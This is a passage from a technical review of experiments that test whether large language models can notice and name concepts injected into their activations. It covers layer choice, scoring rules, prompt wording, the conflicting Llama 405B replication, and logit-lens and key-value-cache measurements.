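| Qwen3-235B | 80 of 94 | 85% | 3.6% | Coherent only |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30 of 126 | 24% | 31.7% | Coherent only |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70 of 126 | 56% | 4.3% | Coherent only |
| Gemma3-27B | 37 of 62 | 60% | 38.2% | All |

Opus 4.1's best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, close to Gemma's 60%. In Lederman and Mahowald's sweep, the two largest open models did well at much earlier layers. Some of this gap could come from scoring, since Lindsey also required the model to name the concept correctly. But scoring can't easily explain why Llama detected so little at 56% of its depth, nearly the same relative depth as Gemma's chosen layer.

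The evidence on Qwen3-235B is inconsistent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested it at layer 75, which is 80% of its depth, at strength 4. With Lindsey's prompt, the model detected injections more often than Gemma did at Gemma's best setting, and gave no false positives. At layer 80, Lederman and Mahowald found almost no detection. Both groups used the word recipe and raw strengths. Their concept lists and graders differ, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. Running both groups' code on the same concepts at layers 70 to 80 would show whether the gap comes from the model or the software. Until then, it's safest not to assume that the best layer is early in large models.

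### The conflict over Llama 405B

Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama 405B detected nearly a third of injections at its better layers. In a replication posted on LessWrong in 2026, the same model never passed. The researcher, who worked independently on a limited budget, concluded that models of this size cannot in general pass Lindsey's test, and suggested that Anthropic's post-training explains Claude's success.

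The replication injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, which is 67% of the way through the model, to match Lindsey's best layer in Claude. It used strengths of 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18 and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials for each combination, or 400 in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies by Lindsey's strict criteria, which require more than a claim of detection. None of the 400 replies passed, and none of 80 control trials produced a false positive. Further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 also found nothing.

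These layers run from 56% to 79% of the model's depth. Lederman and Mahowald found the most detection near layer 30 and only 4.3% at layer 70, the shallowest layer the replication tested. The replication did not test layers 20 to 65, so it does not conflict with their results there.

Most of the strengths may also have been outside the useful range. In the replication, replies at low strengths were coherent but lacked the concept, while replies at high strengths named the concept but were nonsensical. For "all caps", the change came at a strength of about 11, which is also where Lederman and Mahowald saw coherence collapse. This suggests that the two studies measure strength on similar scales. If so, three of the five strengths (12, 15 and 18) were too high and one (5) was too low. Only strength 10 was in the useful range, and it accounts for 80 of the 400 trials. At a detection rate of 4.3%,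 80 trials would produce three or four detections. If half of those also named the concept, the chance of seeing no passes would be about 18%. That chance would be higher if many replies were garbled, because the replication counts garbled replies as failures and Lederman and Mahowald exclude them.

The result still limits how often Llama could pass at those settings. If each trial had a probability p of passing, the chance of 400 failures would be (1 − p)^400. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.75%, so the average pass rate over the tested combinations is very probably below that. An individual combination could still have a higher rate, because each had only 20 trials, and 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

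The limit also applies only to the two concepts tested. In Gemma, about half of 500 concepts were poorly detected, with an average detection rate of 8.8%. If Llama's concepts vary as much, two drawn at random would both come from the poorly detected half about a quarter of the time. The replication's author chose the two because they worked in Claude, but a concept that works in one model may not work in another.

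To fit the model on rented hardware, the author also stored its numbers in 8 bits each instead of the usual 16. This rounding could in principle distort the internal state that detection depends on. The author lists it as a possible reason for the null result but could not afford to check.

A small experiment could distinguish these explanations by running the 8-bit model at layer 30 and strengths of 7 to 10 on 30 different concepts, and scoring detection separately from naming. If the true detection rate were close to 31.7%, 30 trials would almost certainly include several detections. Those detections would show that neither the rounding nor the replication's code prevents detection, and that the null result came from the choice of layer, strength, concept or criterion. If there were no detections, that would suggest the rounding or the code is responsible, and a repeat at 16 bits could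 then show which. Lederman and Mahowald could also apply the strict criterion to their existing Llama replies, layer by layer. If almost none pass at any layer, both studies would indicate that Llama rarely meets Lindsey's full standard, though it often claims a detection.

A model's score can differ greatly between nearby layers even when the injections have the same relative strength. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested the base model of OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers. They injected a vector into one of nine sentences, scaled to four times the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer, and had the model say which sentence it was. The model chose correctly 89.6% of the time when the injection was at the first layer (layer 0), but only 37.7% when it was at layer 6, compared with 11% for guessing. Locating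 an injection is a different task from noticing one, so layer 0 may be a poor choice for a detection test. But the result shows that a model with a weak score at one layer may still have the ability.

### Why the best cell looks better than it is

Testing many layers and strengths and reporting only the best result tends to overstate how well a model detects injected concepts, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to chance.

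Consider a model that can't tell which of five sentences received an injection and guesses at random. It will be right 20% of the time on average. Test it with 20 trials in each of 50 cells, and assume that the cells are independent. In any one cell, the chance of 8 or more correct answers out of 20 is about 3.2%. The chance that at least one of the 50 cells reaches 8 is

1 − (1 − 0.032)^50 ≈ 0.80

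If only one combination of layer and strength were tested, a score of 8 out of 20 (40%, twice the rate of guessing) would look like good evidence, since it would occur by chance only about one time in thirty. But when the best result is picked from the whole grid of combinations, a model with no ability to detect injected concepts will score at least that high four times out of five.

This error can also create a false trend with size. Larger models usually have more layers, so testing every layer at one strength gives them more chances of a high score by luck. If each layer gets 20 trials and a guess is right 20% of the time, the best layer's score would average about 39% in a 26-layer model and about 45% in a 126-layer model, even if neither model could do the task. The best scores would then rise with size.

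Neighbouring cells are not independent, because they usually share the same concepts and injections at layers 36 and 37 have similar effects, so the inflation is smaller than these figures. It is also smaller when a model almost never reports an injection when there is none, because chance then produces few successes. But a model with a small real ability can still look much better than it is. *Introspection or entropy?* tests 35 cells for each model and charts each model's peak rate. If a model had a true rate of 10% in every cell, with 50 independent trials in each, its best cell would show a rate of about 20% on average. Lindsey's comparison of Claude models also uses the best layer and strength for each model.

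Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the cell on one set of trials and measuring the rate on another. Zou and colleagues do this for three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They choose the layer and strength that work best for each model on a calibration set, then test on token positions outside that set. They also keep only the 300 concepts that each model located best in calibration. Their test scores therefore have little best-cell bias, but they measure performance on each model's easiest concepts. That would matter in a comparison of sizes, since the 300 concepts kept for one model may be easier than those kept for another.

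Rubin and colleagues choose their settings on two random draws of test data and score them on a third, repeating this so that each draw is used once for scoring. The released base model did best at layer 0 and strength 4 in all three rounds, which suggests that the setting's advantage is real. However, the rounds aren't independent tests because they share data, and the team had looked at the whole sweep before making this their main setting.

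Gemma's best cell is probably less inflated, because with 500 concepts and 100 trials each, chance has little effect on the result. The separate test matters most for small sweeps, which are common in replications on large models because those models take more compute to run. A fair comparison of sizes would give every model the same number of cells, spaced by relative depth, with enough strengths to cover the range from no effect to garbled text. It would then pick each model's cell on one half of the concepts and report C, D and the false-positive rate on the other half.

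## Asking the question and scoring the reply

After researchers choose a layer and a strength, they ask the model about injected thoughts, and it replies in ordinary sentences that must be scored. A study with 500 concepts and 100 trials per concept produces 50,000 replies, so researchers have another language model grade them using written rules. These rules differ between studies, and the choice of rule can double or halve a model's score.

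### What the grader has to reject

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a separate grading prompt for each score. For detection, a bare "Yes" passes, but garbled strings such as "violent crash violent violent violent" fail.

The grading prompt for introspection follows Lindsey's rules, under which the reply must name the concept, but only after claiming to notice it. "Yes, I detect a volcano" also fails because it could describe an object instead of a thought. But "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" volcanoes passes, which is questionable. A model that an injection has pushed toward volcanoes might well write that without having noticed anything odd.

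Lederman and Mahowald use one longer grading prompt to judge coherence, detection and naming, and to record whether the model named the concept before or after claiming to notice it. They tell the grader to be generous about naming, so it accepts "hamburger" for food and "cold" for snow. They found it too generous at times, and in one experiment they replaced it with a search for the exact word. But an exact search misses "sea" when the concept is oceans, and it counts the word even when it appears in a denial.

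### One set of replies, three scores

The same model can score very differently on detection, introspection and forced identification. Measuring forced identification requires a second run of the same injections, in which the experimenter writes "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and the model finishes the sentence.

The table shows eight invented trials in which a researcher injects "ocean", scored by the rules of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

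| Reply to the question | Detection | Introspection | Ending after the supplied "Yes" | Forced identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I notice an injected thought about the ocean." | Pass | Pass | "the ocean" | Pass |
| "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is about apples." | Pass | Fail | "apples" | Fail |
| "Yes, something is unusual, but I can't say what." | Pass | Fail | "waves" | Pass |
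| "Ocean. Yes, I notice an injected thought." | Pass | Fail | "the ocean" | Pass |
| "No, I detect nothing. All is calm, like the ocean." | Fail | Fail | "the sea" | Pass |
| "No, I do not detect an injected thought." | Fail | Fail | "the sea" | Pass |
| "I am an AI and have no thoughts to detect." | Fail | Fail | "the ocean" | Pass |
| "ocean waves ocean ocean ocean" | Fail | Fail | "ocean ocean ocean" | Fail |

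The same model scores 50% on detection, 12.5% on introspection and 75% on forced identification. Leaving out garbled replies, as Lederman and Mahowald do, would raise its detection rate to 4 out of 7, or 57%.

Gemma3-27B also scores differently on detection and identification. On a random 100 of the 500 concepts, it detected 39.5% of injections but named 57.7% under forced identification, so it can often name a concept whose injection it would not have detected. When it did report a detection, the rate at which it named the right concept ranged from 46.9% for concepts it seldom detects to 66.1% for concepts it detects in at least 90% of trials.

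Multiplying those two figures by Gemma's average detection rate of 38.2% gives an introspection rate between about 18% and 25%. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of trials on a similar standard, so the two models are probably about equal. Comparing Gemma's 38.2% directly with Claude's 20% would make a 27-billion-parameter open model seem nearly twice as good at this as Anthropic's best model at the time. The match is only approximate because the graders and concept lists differ.

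### Seven ways to ask

A model's answer also depends on how the researcher asks the question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests seven versions of the prompt on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, keeping each model's injection the same.

| Version | What changes | Result in the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Lindsey's wording: injections on half of the trials | No false positives, moderate detection |
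| Alternative | Adds: if you detect nothing, talk about a concept of your choice | No false positives, moderate detection |
| Skeptical | Claims injections on only 20% of trials and urges caution | No false positives, moderate detection |
| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept | No false positives, moderate detection |
| Structured | Demands a fixed format, "Detection: Yes/No" | Detection suppressed in Gemma, not in Qwen |
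| Unprompted | Drops the explanation and asks whether the model notices anything unusual | More false positives, less detection |
| Hints | Describes injections as strong associations, "on the tip of your tongue" | More false positives, less detection |

The alternative version repeats Lindsey's check for whether a model claims a detection just to bring up the concept. The anti-reward version tests for the same problem by penalizing any mention of the concept. Detection persisted in both versions, which is good evidence against that explanation for these two models.

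The hints version failed because its description of how an injection might feel fits ordinary processing well enough that a model can agree with it when nothing has been injected. Describing the sensation to help a small model may therefore lead it to say "Yes" on control trials too, in which case a "Yes" is no longer evidence of detection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* takes the structured result as consistent with detection being more robust in larger models. Two models are weak evidence for this, since Qwen differs from Gemma in developer, architecture and training as well as in size. Gemma's own replies suggest that the format is a simpler explanation than size. When Gemma detects chocolate, it begins "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes." before saying anything about an injected thought. A fixed format removes these opening words and requires the verdict at once, when Gemma's default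 is still "No". If so, the format hid an ability that Gemma has, and a researcher who used only this format on a range of models could mistake differences in style for differences in ability.

The framing of the conversation also affects the results. Gemma still detected injections, though less often, and gave no false positives when the researchers dropped its usual chat formatting, removed the speaker labels, or put the question to the "user" instead of the assistant. It did give false positives when they presented the exchange as fiction, either as a dialogue between characters named Alice and Bob or as a story about an AI reporting its internal state.

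The trial number can cause false positives. The question opens with "Trial 1", "Trial 2" and so on, and Gemma gave no false positives on trials 1 to 10. Some higher numbers caused false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report an injected thought about apples.

### "Apple" and other wrong guesses

Gemma is one of several models, from four different companies, that often name "apple" when they guess wrong. Lederman and Mahowald collected 4,733 replies in which Qwen3-235B claimed to detect a concept but named the wrong one. The concept was "apple" in 3,542 of them (74.8%), and "dog" came next at 6.0%. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess for Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%, and the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 favoured it on control trials.

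For Qwen, "apple" looks like a default noun. With no injection, it gives "apple" a probability of 97% in reply to "Name a word" and 35% in reply to "Name a noun, any noun", but only 2.4% in reply to "Pick a random word". The injection prompt doesn't bring out "apple" by itself, since without an injection the word's probability never rises above 0.014% at any layer. Llama doesn't have this default. It gives "apple" 0.01% in reply to "Name a word" and is more likely to say "Cloud", yet "apple" is still its most common wrong guess after an injection. Lederman and Mahowald leave the cause open.

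With "apple" removed, Qwen's wrong guesses were still more concrete than the injected concepts (4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point scale of human ratings) and more pleasant (6.59 against 5.79 on a nine-point scale). When the models guess wrong, they name common, pleasant, concrete things whatever the concept was. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with access to the concept would instead make related mistakes, such as guessing "river" for "ocean". On their view, which they call content-agnostic, the model detects that something is unusual but can't identify the concept, and then makes up an answer. They compare this to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's account in psychology, in which people invent plausible reasons for behaviour whose causes they can't observe.

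The wrong guesses support this view less than they appear to, because the grading prompt reserves the label "wrong" for concepts with no semantic connection to the injected one. A reply of "river" for "ocean" would count as correct, so the wrong guesses are unrelated to the concept partly because the grader has already removed the related ones. Giving near misses their own label would fix this. Researchers could then check whether near misses are more common than they would be if each guess were paired with a random concept from the list. Qwen's heavy reliance on "apple" would remain either way, and it shows that the model usually has a stock answer ready.

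### Moving naming without moving noticing

If noticing and naming are separate processes, researchers should be able to change one without much affecting the other. Lederman and Mahowald tried this in two ways.

First, the concept word replaced the assistant's "Ok." before the question, so the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. On control trials, which had the word but no injection, neither model claimed a detection. On injected trials, naming the concept improved more than detection at every layer in both models.

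| Model and layer | Score | With "Ok." | With the concept word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, layer 35 | Naming | 6.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, layer 75 | Detection | 22.7% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, layer 40 | Naming | 8.1% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, layer 40 | Detection | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The Qwen rows show the largest gain for each score. The two Llama rows can be compared directly because they come from the same layer. Detection rose by 7.8 points and naming by 9.3. Naming only counts when the model also claims a detection, and among detections, the share with the right name rose from about 28% to about 48%. Having the word in the conversation evidently helped the model choose a name once it had answered yes, which is unsurprising because it could copy the word. The gain in detection is more informative, because it suggests that detection and naming are not entirely independent.

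In the other test, on Qwen, the injection stopped before the reply. Compared with continuous injection, this reduced mentions of the concept at layers 50 to 90 but hardly changed detection. The drop in mentions was significant at each of those layers (p < 0.001) and borderline at layer 45. Detection did not differ significantly at four layers. At most of the others it was slightly higher with continuous injection, but at layer 80 it was slightly higher when the injection stopped early (3.6% against 2.4%).

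Lederman and Mahowald conclude that, in general, the model settles on its guess after detecting the injection, while steering continues. The results at early layers fit this less well. Qwen detects injections best around layer 30, where stopping the injection didn't significantly reduce mentions of the concept. Something about the concept must already have reached the model's stored record of the prompt, which is available to later tokens through attention.

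When concepts were injected at layers 20 to 35, Qwen gave its wrong guesses about 12 words into the reply and its right answers later, at about 15 words for layer 20 and about 43 for layer 35. A grader that read the replies word by word found that the verdict on detection often came with the first token, wrong names came later, and right names came later still. Lederman and Mahowald's explanation is that the model defaults to "apple" unless steering is strong enough to push it toward the concept. But this is hard to reconcile with the previous experiment, where cutting off the steering at those same layers didn't significantly reduce mentions. The correct replies may simply be longer and more hesitant, with more description before the name.

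### Evidence that the signal carries content

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recovered information about the concept from inside a Qwen model after the injection had ended. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effects of an injection persist but reply that this doesn't show the model uses them to recognise the concept. The injection may have made the concept's word more likely without the model having detected anything.

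The evidence from Gemma is harder to dismiss because it concerns the steps that produce the "Yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* breaks the activity of Gemma's MLPs into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to recognisable kinds of text. It identifies a small group in later layers, called gates, that push the answer toward "No" until an injection suppresses them. Features called evidence carriers, most common just after the injection layer, suppress the gates. Some respond to nearly any injection, but others respond to particular content, such as geological terms when the concept is granite or astronomy when it is constellations.

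Switching these features off affects noticing and naming to different degrees. Resetting the top gates to their uninjected level cut detection by about three quarters, from 39.5% to 10.1%, but cut forced identification by only one fifth, from 57.7% to 46.2%. The gates therefore mostly affect noticing. Resetting all of the roughly 441,000 evidence carriers cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8% and forced identification by one third, from 57.7% to 38.3%. The carriers appear to contribute to both processes, which then separate in later layers.

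Gemma's scores by concept support the same conclusion. Gemma detects garlic every time and mirrors never, which rules out a detector that ignores content completely. Some of what Lederman and Mahowald claim can still be true, because a detector could respond to some concepts and not others yet pass on only a yes or a no. The results also leave open whether the model uses the detection to name the concept, or names it because the injection has separately made a word likely.

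### Why naming alone is weak evidence

The second of these routes needs no self-knowledge. A model's score for each candidate word depends on how well the residual stream lines up with that word's output vector w. Just before the output, and ignoring a final rescaling, the score is w · h, where h is the stream. After an injection it becomes

w · (h + s · v) = w · h + s · (w · v)

Suppose the bread vector is (2, −1, 2), as in the earlier example, and the output vector for the word "bread" is (0.5, 0, 0.5). Their dot product is 2, so an injection at strength 4 adds 8 to the score of "bread". This multiplies its odds against a word whose score the injection doesn't change by e^8, or roughly 3,000. The model can then say "bread" without examining its state. An injection at an earlier layer passes through more processing first, but its effect usually persists in some form.

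Forced identification leaves this route open because the experimenter has already supplied the "Yes". *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) shows how large this problem can be in Mamba models, which replace attention with a recurrent state, a running summary of the text that the model updates at every token. Wang and Reid also tested Nemotron 3.5, an NVIDIA model that combines Mamba layers with attention. They asked Lindsey's question and supplied the start of the reply, "The thought is about the word", followed by an opening quotation mark. A trial succeeded if the model's most probable next token was the injected word.

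When Wang and Reid injected a concept into the recurrent state, Mamba-3 named it in 49 of 101 trials and Nemotron in 93 of 99. In one trial the concept was "lightning", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The injection raised "lightning" from 18,967th to first among Mamba-3's candidates for the next token, and from 25,338th to first among Nemotron's.

Neither result shows that the models noticed anything, as Wang and Reid acknowledge. To build their vectors, they estimated how a small change in the state affects the model's later output on average, then chose the direction that raises the score of a given word. So adding that direction is close to telling the model to say the word. The injections were also large, at eight times the average size of the model's normal activity in each layer they edited.

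Their other experiments show that the same kind of edit can push a model towards a particular word on questions unrelated to injection. For instance, they asked the models to name a country and edited the recurrent state to favour one the model wouldn't have chosen, such as Brazil over Canada. With their best method, the new word entered the top five candidates in 662 of 728 trials for Mamba-3 and 489 of 621 for Nemotron. The edits were not identical to those in the injected-thought test, but these results make it hard to interpret a correct name in that test as a report about the model's own state.

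Naming scores of this kind would also be misleading about the effect of model size. Mamba-3, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 49%, while Mamba-2, with 2.7 billion, named 4 of 99 words, and Mamba-1, with 2.8 billion, named none. Nemotron's score fell from 94% to zero when Wang and Reid injected the concept into its residual stream instead, with the same question and the same supplied "Yes". Comparing models by these scores would mostly measure where the injection went and how easily it reached the output. A fairer test would repeat each injection with a supplied opening that mentions no injected thought, such as "The word I will write next is", and count only how much more often the model names the concept when the opening claims a detection.

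## Measuring a response the model does not put into words

A detection rate misses any injection that shifts the yes–no gap without changing the answer to "Yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without having it write a reply. They also removed the concept vector before asking the question, so the model could respond only to traces the injection had left in its stored record of the earlier text.

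### The key-value cache

Programmers call that record the key-value cache. In a transformer, a token gets information from earlier tokens through attention. At every layer, each token produces a key, which is a vector that later tokens can match against, and a value, which holds the information those tokens receive. The current token also produces a query, which the layer compares with every earlier key. The layer turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1 and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's residual stream. If two earlier tokens have the values (2, 0) and (0, 4) and the weights 0.9 and 0.1, the current token receives (1.8, 0.4).

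Later text can't change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the program computes them once and stores them in a cache. This saves time, and it also lets researchers alter a model's record of the conversation without disturbing how the model processes the next question.

### Injecting first and asking afterwards

The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers add the concept vector at layers 21 to 42 of 64 while the model processes the first turn. This turn consists of an explanation adapted from Lindsey's and a preset assistant reply containing only a pair of brackets.
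2. They remove the vector. The keys and values already in the cache keep its effect.
3. They add a second user message, which asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, and supply the opening of the reply, "The answer is".
4. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next token, and compare them with a run on the same text without an injection.

In both runs, the first message tells the model that a concept has been injected. A model that relied on this statement would always answer "yes". Without an injection, Qwen gave "yes" a probability of 0.2%, so its default "No" is strong enough to override the prompt.

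The design excludes several explanations. The model can't infer the injection from its own odd wording, because the researchers fixed every word in advance. The vector can't directly push the answer toward "yes", because it is no longer applied when the model reads the question. The model also can't reason its way to an answer in writing, because the measurement covers a single token, as the same team (vgel, Vaněk and colleagues) points out on LessWrong. Any difference between the two runs must come through the cache. That difference could still arise because the injection makes the model less likely to answer "No" to any question, which is how *Introspection or entropy?* explains such shifts in 14 open-weight models and *Introspection or confusion?* explains them in models with 22 billion parameters or fewer.

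### From 0.3% to 39.9%

With no further information in the prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. In sampled replies, the model would deny the injection almost every time. An 80% chance of detecting this difference by sampling would require about 39,000 trials with an injection and as many without. Reading the logits takes one pass with the injection and one without.

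The researchers then added a document to the first message. It explains how attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, argues that transformers can therefore access their earlier states, and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the injection raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9%, while false positives rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. The injection now moved the yes–no gap by about 4.4, from −4.8 to −0.4, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by roughly 80.

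The average does not show how detection differs between concepts. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025), the blog post where the experiment began, the paper's lead author injected "cat" and "bread" into the same model. With the document, "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.76% to 53.1%, and "bread" raised it to 20.2%. At temperature 0 the model would answer "yes" for "cat" and "no" for "bread", although both injections made "yes" much more likely. The nine concepts in the paper may also be easier to detect than most, since vgel and colleagues chose them partly on detection performance.

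### What the document changes

Vogel also tried a prompt that gave the wrong injection location and one that replaced the document with meaningless Latin filler of the same length. The last column of the table shows the changes in the yes–no gap, calculated from the probabilities for "cat".

| Prompt | P(yes), no injection | P(yes), "cat" injected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.15% | 0.52% | +1.3 |
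| Document | 0.76% | 53.1% | +5.0 |
| Document, wrong location | 3.3% | 22.3% | +2.1 |
| Filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | +5.4 |

Vogel concluded from the probabilities that length can't be the only reason the document works, because filler of the same length reached only 4.2%. The gaps, however, suggest that for this concept the document weakened the model's default "No" without making the model more sensitive to the injection. The injection moved the gap slightly further with filler than with the document, but from a much lower starting point (−8.5 against −4.9). The sensitivity may come from the text's length, which gives the injection many more tokens to act on. Wording still matters, since a single false sentence about the location more than halved the shift.

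The full paper tests 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the intervention with six background texts. It scores each by balanced accuracy, the average of P(yes) with an injection and P(no) without one, so guessing scores 50%. The result with the document is about 70% on this measure. The description did not have to be accurate. When the prompt wrongly told the model that researchers had fine-tuned its weights toward a concept, the same document gave 84%. The best prompt, also at 84%, asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient and used the Latin filler as background. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede that a model could answer this vague question from the direct effect of the concept, without noticing any intervention.

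In their ICML abstract, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues credited the improvement to "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms". In the current abstract, they refer instead to a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, which fits the results better. Background text can also make detection worse. A poetic passage about attention raised the probability of "yes" to 47% with no injection, and injecting a concept then lowered it. Every prompt therefore needs its own run without an injection.

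### Measuring identification in bits

The researchers tested whether the cache also carries information about which concept was injected. They used the numbered list of nine concepts described earlier, shuffled it between trials, and left out a tenth option, "no injection". They read the probabilities of the digits and computed the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's answer, which measures how much the answer reveals about the concept.

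The unit is the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so it halves the possibilities. Picking out one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂(9), or about 3.17 bits, because 2 multiplied by itself 3.17 times is 9. A model that always chose correctly would reach this ceiling, and a model whose answers had nothing to do with the injection would score zero. In between, the formula is

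I = H(answer) − H(answer, given the injected concept)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …), with one term for each possible answer.

Suppose a model answers "programming" for four of the nine concepts and "truth" for the other five, and always gives the same answer for the same concept. Knowing the injected concept then makes the answer certain, so the second term is zero. The first term is −(4/9) log₂(4/9) − (5/9) log₂(5/9), or about 0.99 bits. This is nearly a third of the maximum, even though the model names only two concepts correctly.

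Qwen's results look similar. The information rose from 0.61 bits without the document to 1.05 bits with it, a third of the ceiling. With the document, the model correctly chose programming 99.7% of the time and truth 95.6% of the time, but these two words also made up three quarters of all its answers. It correctly chose love 38.9% of the time, eight times its average rate of choosing that word. Accuracy was again low for cats and bread, at under 1%. Yet injecting "cat" raised "yes" to 53% in Vogel's post, so the model can respond strongly to a concept that it can't pick from a list.

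The list helps a great deal. The model failed when vgel and colleagues let it name the concept freely. Vogel had also tried writing the start of the model's reply, which claimed a detection and stopped just before naming the concept. The probability of "cat" peaked at about 0.5%, and the injection mostly boosted words from the prompt, such as "inject", "concept" and "thought".

The highest score in the paper, 1.66 bits, came from a poetic question combined with a text on the history of introspection in psychology, though detection was at chance with that prompt. Across all 24 prompts, those with a higher probability of "yes" under injection tended to yield more information about the concept (a correlation of 0.68), which the researchers take as a hint that the two abilities share a source. But the probability of "yes" under injection doesn't account for false positives, so a prompt can score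 well on it just by making the model more likely to say "yes" whether or not a concept was injected. The best score also depends partly on how many prompts the team tried, since it was 1.36 bits when they had tried only 16.

### Reading the layers before the output

These digit probabilities come from layer 62 of 64, not from the model's final output. The researchers read them with the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The residual stream has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply the model's last step to any layer as if it were the final one:

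logits at a layer = W · LayerNorm(h)

Here h is the stream at that layer, W holds the output vectors of all the tokens, and LayerNorm is the final rescaling.

Suppose the output vector for "Yes" minus the one for "No" is (1, −1, 0), and the stream at layer 60 is (3, 1, 2). Ignoring the rescaling, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2, which gives "Yes" a probability of 88%. If the remaining layers add (−4, 2, 0), the stream becomes (−1, 3, 2), the gap falls to −4, and the probability of "Yes" drops to 2%. The model answers "No", though the lens reading a few layers earlier was clearly "Yes".

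In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the injection ends at layer 42, but no signal appears until about layer 48. The difference between injected and uninjected runs is largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approaches 100% in injected runs. The difference then shrinks sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about the injected concept also peaks at layers 61 and 62 and then drops.

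Why the signal weakens is unknown. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may discourage claims of unusual abilities, that such claims may be rare in the pretraining text, or that the model may default to a cautious "no" when a question is unfamiliar. They test none of these explanations. The gates in Gemma3-27B, which hold the answer at "No" until an injection suppresses them, could be the same mechanism. However, a habit of denial doesn't easily explain why the concept information also drops, because in that test the model chooses among digits. The final layers may instead change the residual stream in ways that make both signals less clear.

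Vogel warns that the lens applies a step suited to the last layer, so it can miss information that earlier layers store in other directions. Layers before 48 may therefore carry a signal even though the lens shows none. A high reading for "yes" in the middle layers also means little without a control, because in Vogel's plots "yes" rose between about layers 52 and 62 even when nothing had been injected, though less than with an injection. An earlier rise, at layers 46 to 52, appeared only when the injection was strong and the prompt included the document.

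### Two models of about 70 billion parameters

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B with three versions of each vector instead of ten. The table shows results for a prompt that describes the injection correctly, and its last column gives the best result over all 24 prompts.

| Model | Accuracy, no document | Accuracy, with document | Most information about the concept |
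|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% | 1.66 bits |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% | 0.92 bits |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% | 1.19 bits |

Both larger models responded to injections, and in both the signal weakened in the final layers. But the document that helped the two Qwen models lowered Llama's accuracy to 37.9%, because Llama then answered "yes" 97% of the time when no concept was injected. That accuracy implies that Llama answered "yes" about 73% of the time when a concept was injected, so the injection changed its answers considerably, but in the wrong direction.

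The table shows no consistent ranking by size. Llama comes first without the document and last with it, and the smallest model carries the most information about the concept. The correlation between detection and identification was also no longer significant in the larger models (0.23 and 0.19). A comparison based on one prompt could have ranked any of several models first, depending on the prompt.

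### Internal "yes" in the two largest open models

Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected Lindsey's 50 concepts, kept the coherent replies in which the model denied an injection, and used the logit lens to divide the probability of "yes" by that of "no" at each layer. In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in trials without an injection, which is a shift of about 2.3 to 6.9 in the yes–no gap. The ratio fell again in the late layers. An appendix gives the increase in these trials as between a million and a trillion times. The two ranges can't both be typical, and the smaller one is safer to use.

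This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Lederman and Mahowald kept injecting while the model read the question and replied, so the stream they read with the lens still contained the concept vector, and some vectors may favour "yes" over "no" by themselves. The ratio can also change a lot when neither word is likely. If "yes" goes from one in a billion to one in a million at some layer while "no" stays at one in a million, the ratio grows a thousandfold, but the model is still very unlikely to say either word. Reporting both probabilities alongside the ratio would show how often this happens.

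### Models below 32 billion parameters

Vogel calls Qwen2.5-Coder-32B small, but it is the smallest model in these experiments, which run up to 405 billion parameters. The experiments show that a model can deny an injection in its replies while the injection still changes its probabilities. A smaller model's failure to report injections in words is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't respond to them at all. But none of these results shows that a model of 1 or 8 billion parameters does respond. Its probabilities might shift less, or not at all. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B may not even be typical of its own size, since its developers trained it specifically for programming.

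The method is easy to apply to smaller models, because reading logits usually takes far less compute per trial in a small model than in a large one. The Qwen2.5-Coder family includes several smaller versions, so researchers could run the same four steps on each. They would need to try several prompts, given the document's effect on Llama, and to compare changes in the gap instead of changes in P(yes). Suppose an injection raises the gap by 5 in two models, one starting at −8.5 and the other at −3. P(yes) would reach about 3% in the first and 88% in the second, so sampled replies would make two equally sensitive models look very different.

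## Ruling out a general push toward "yes"

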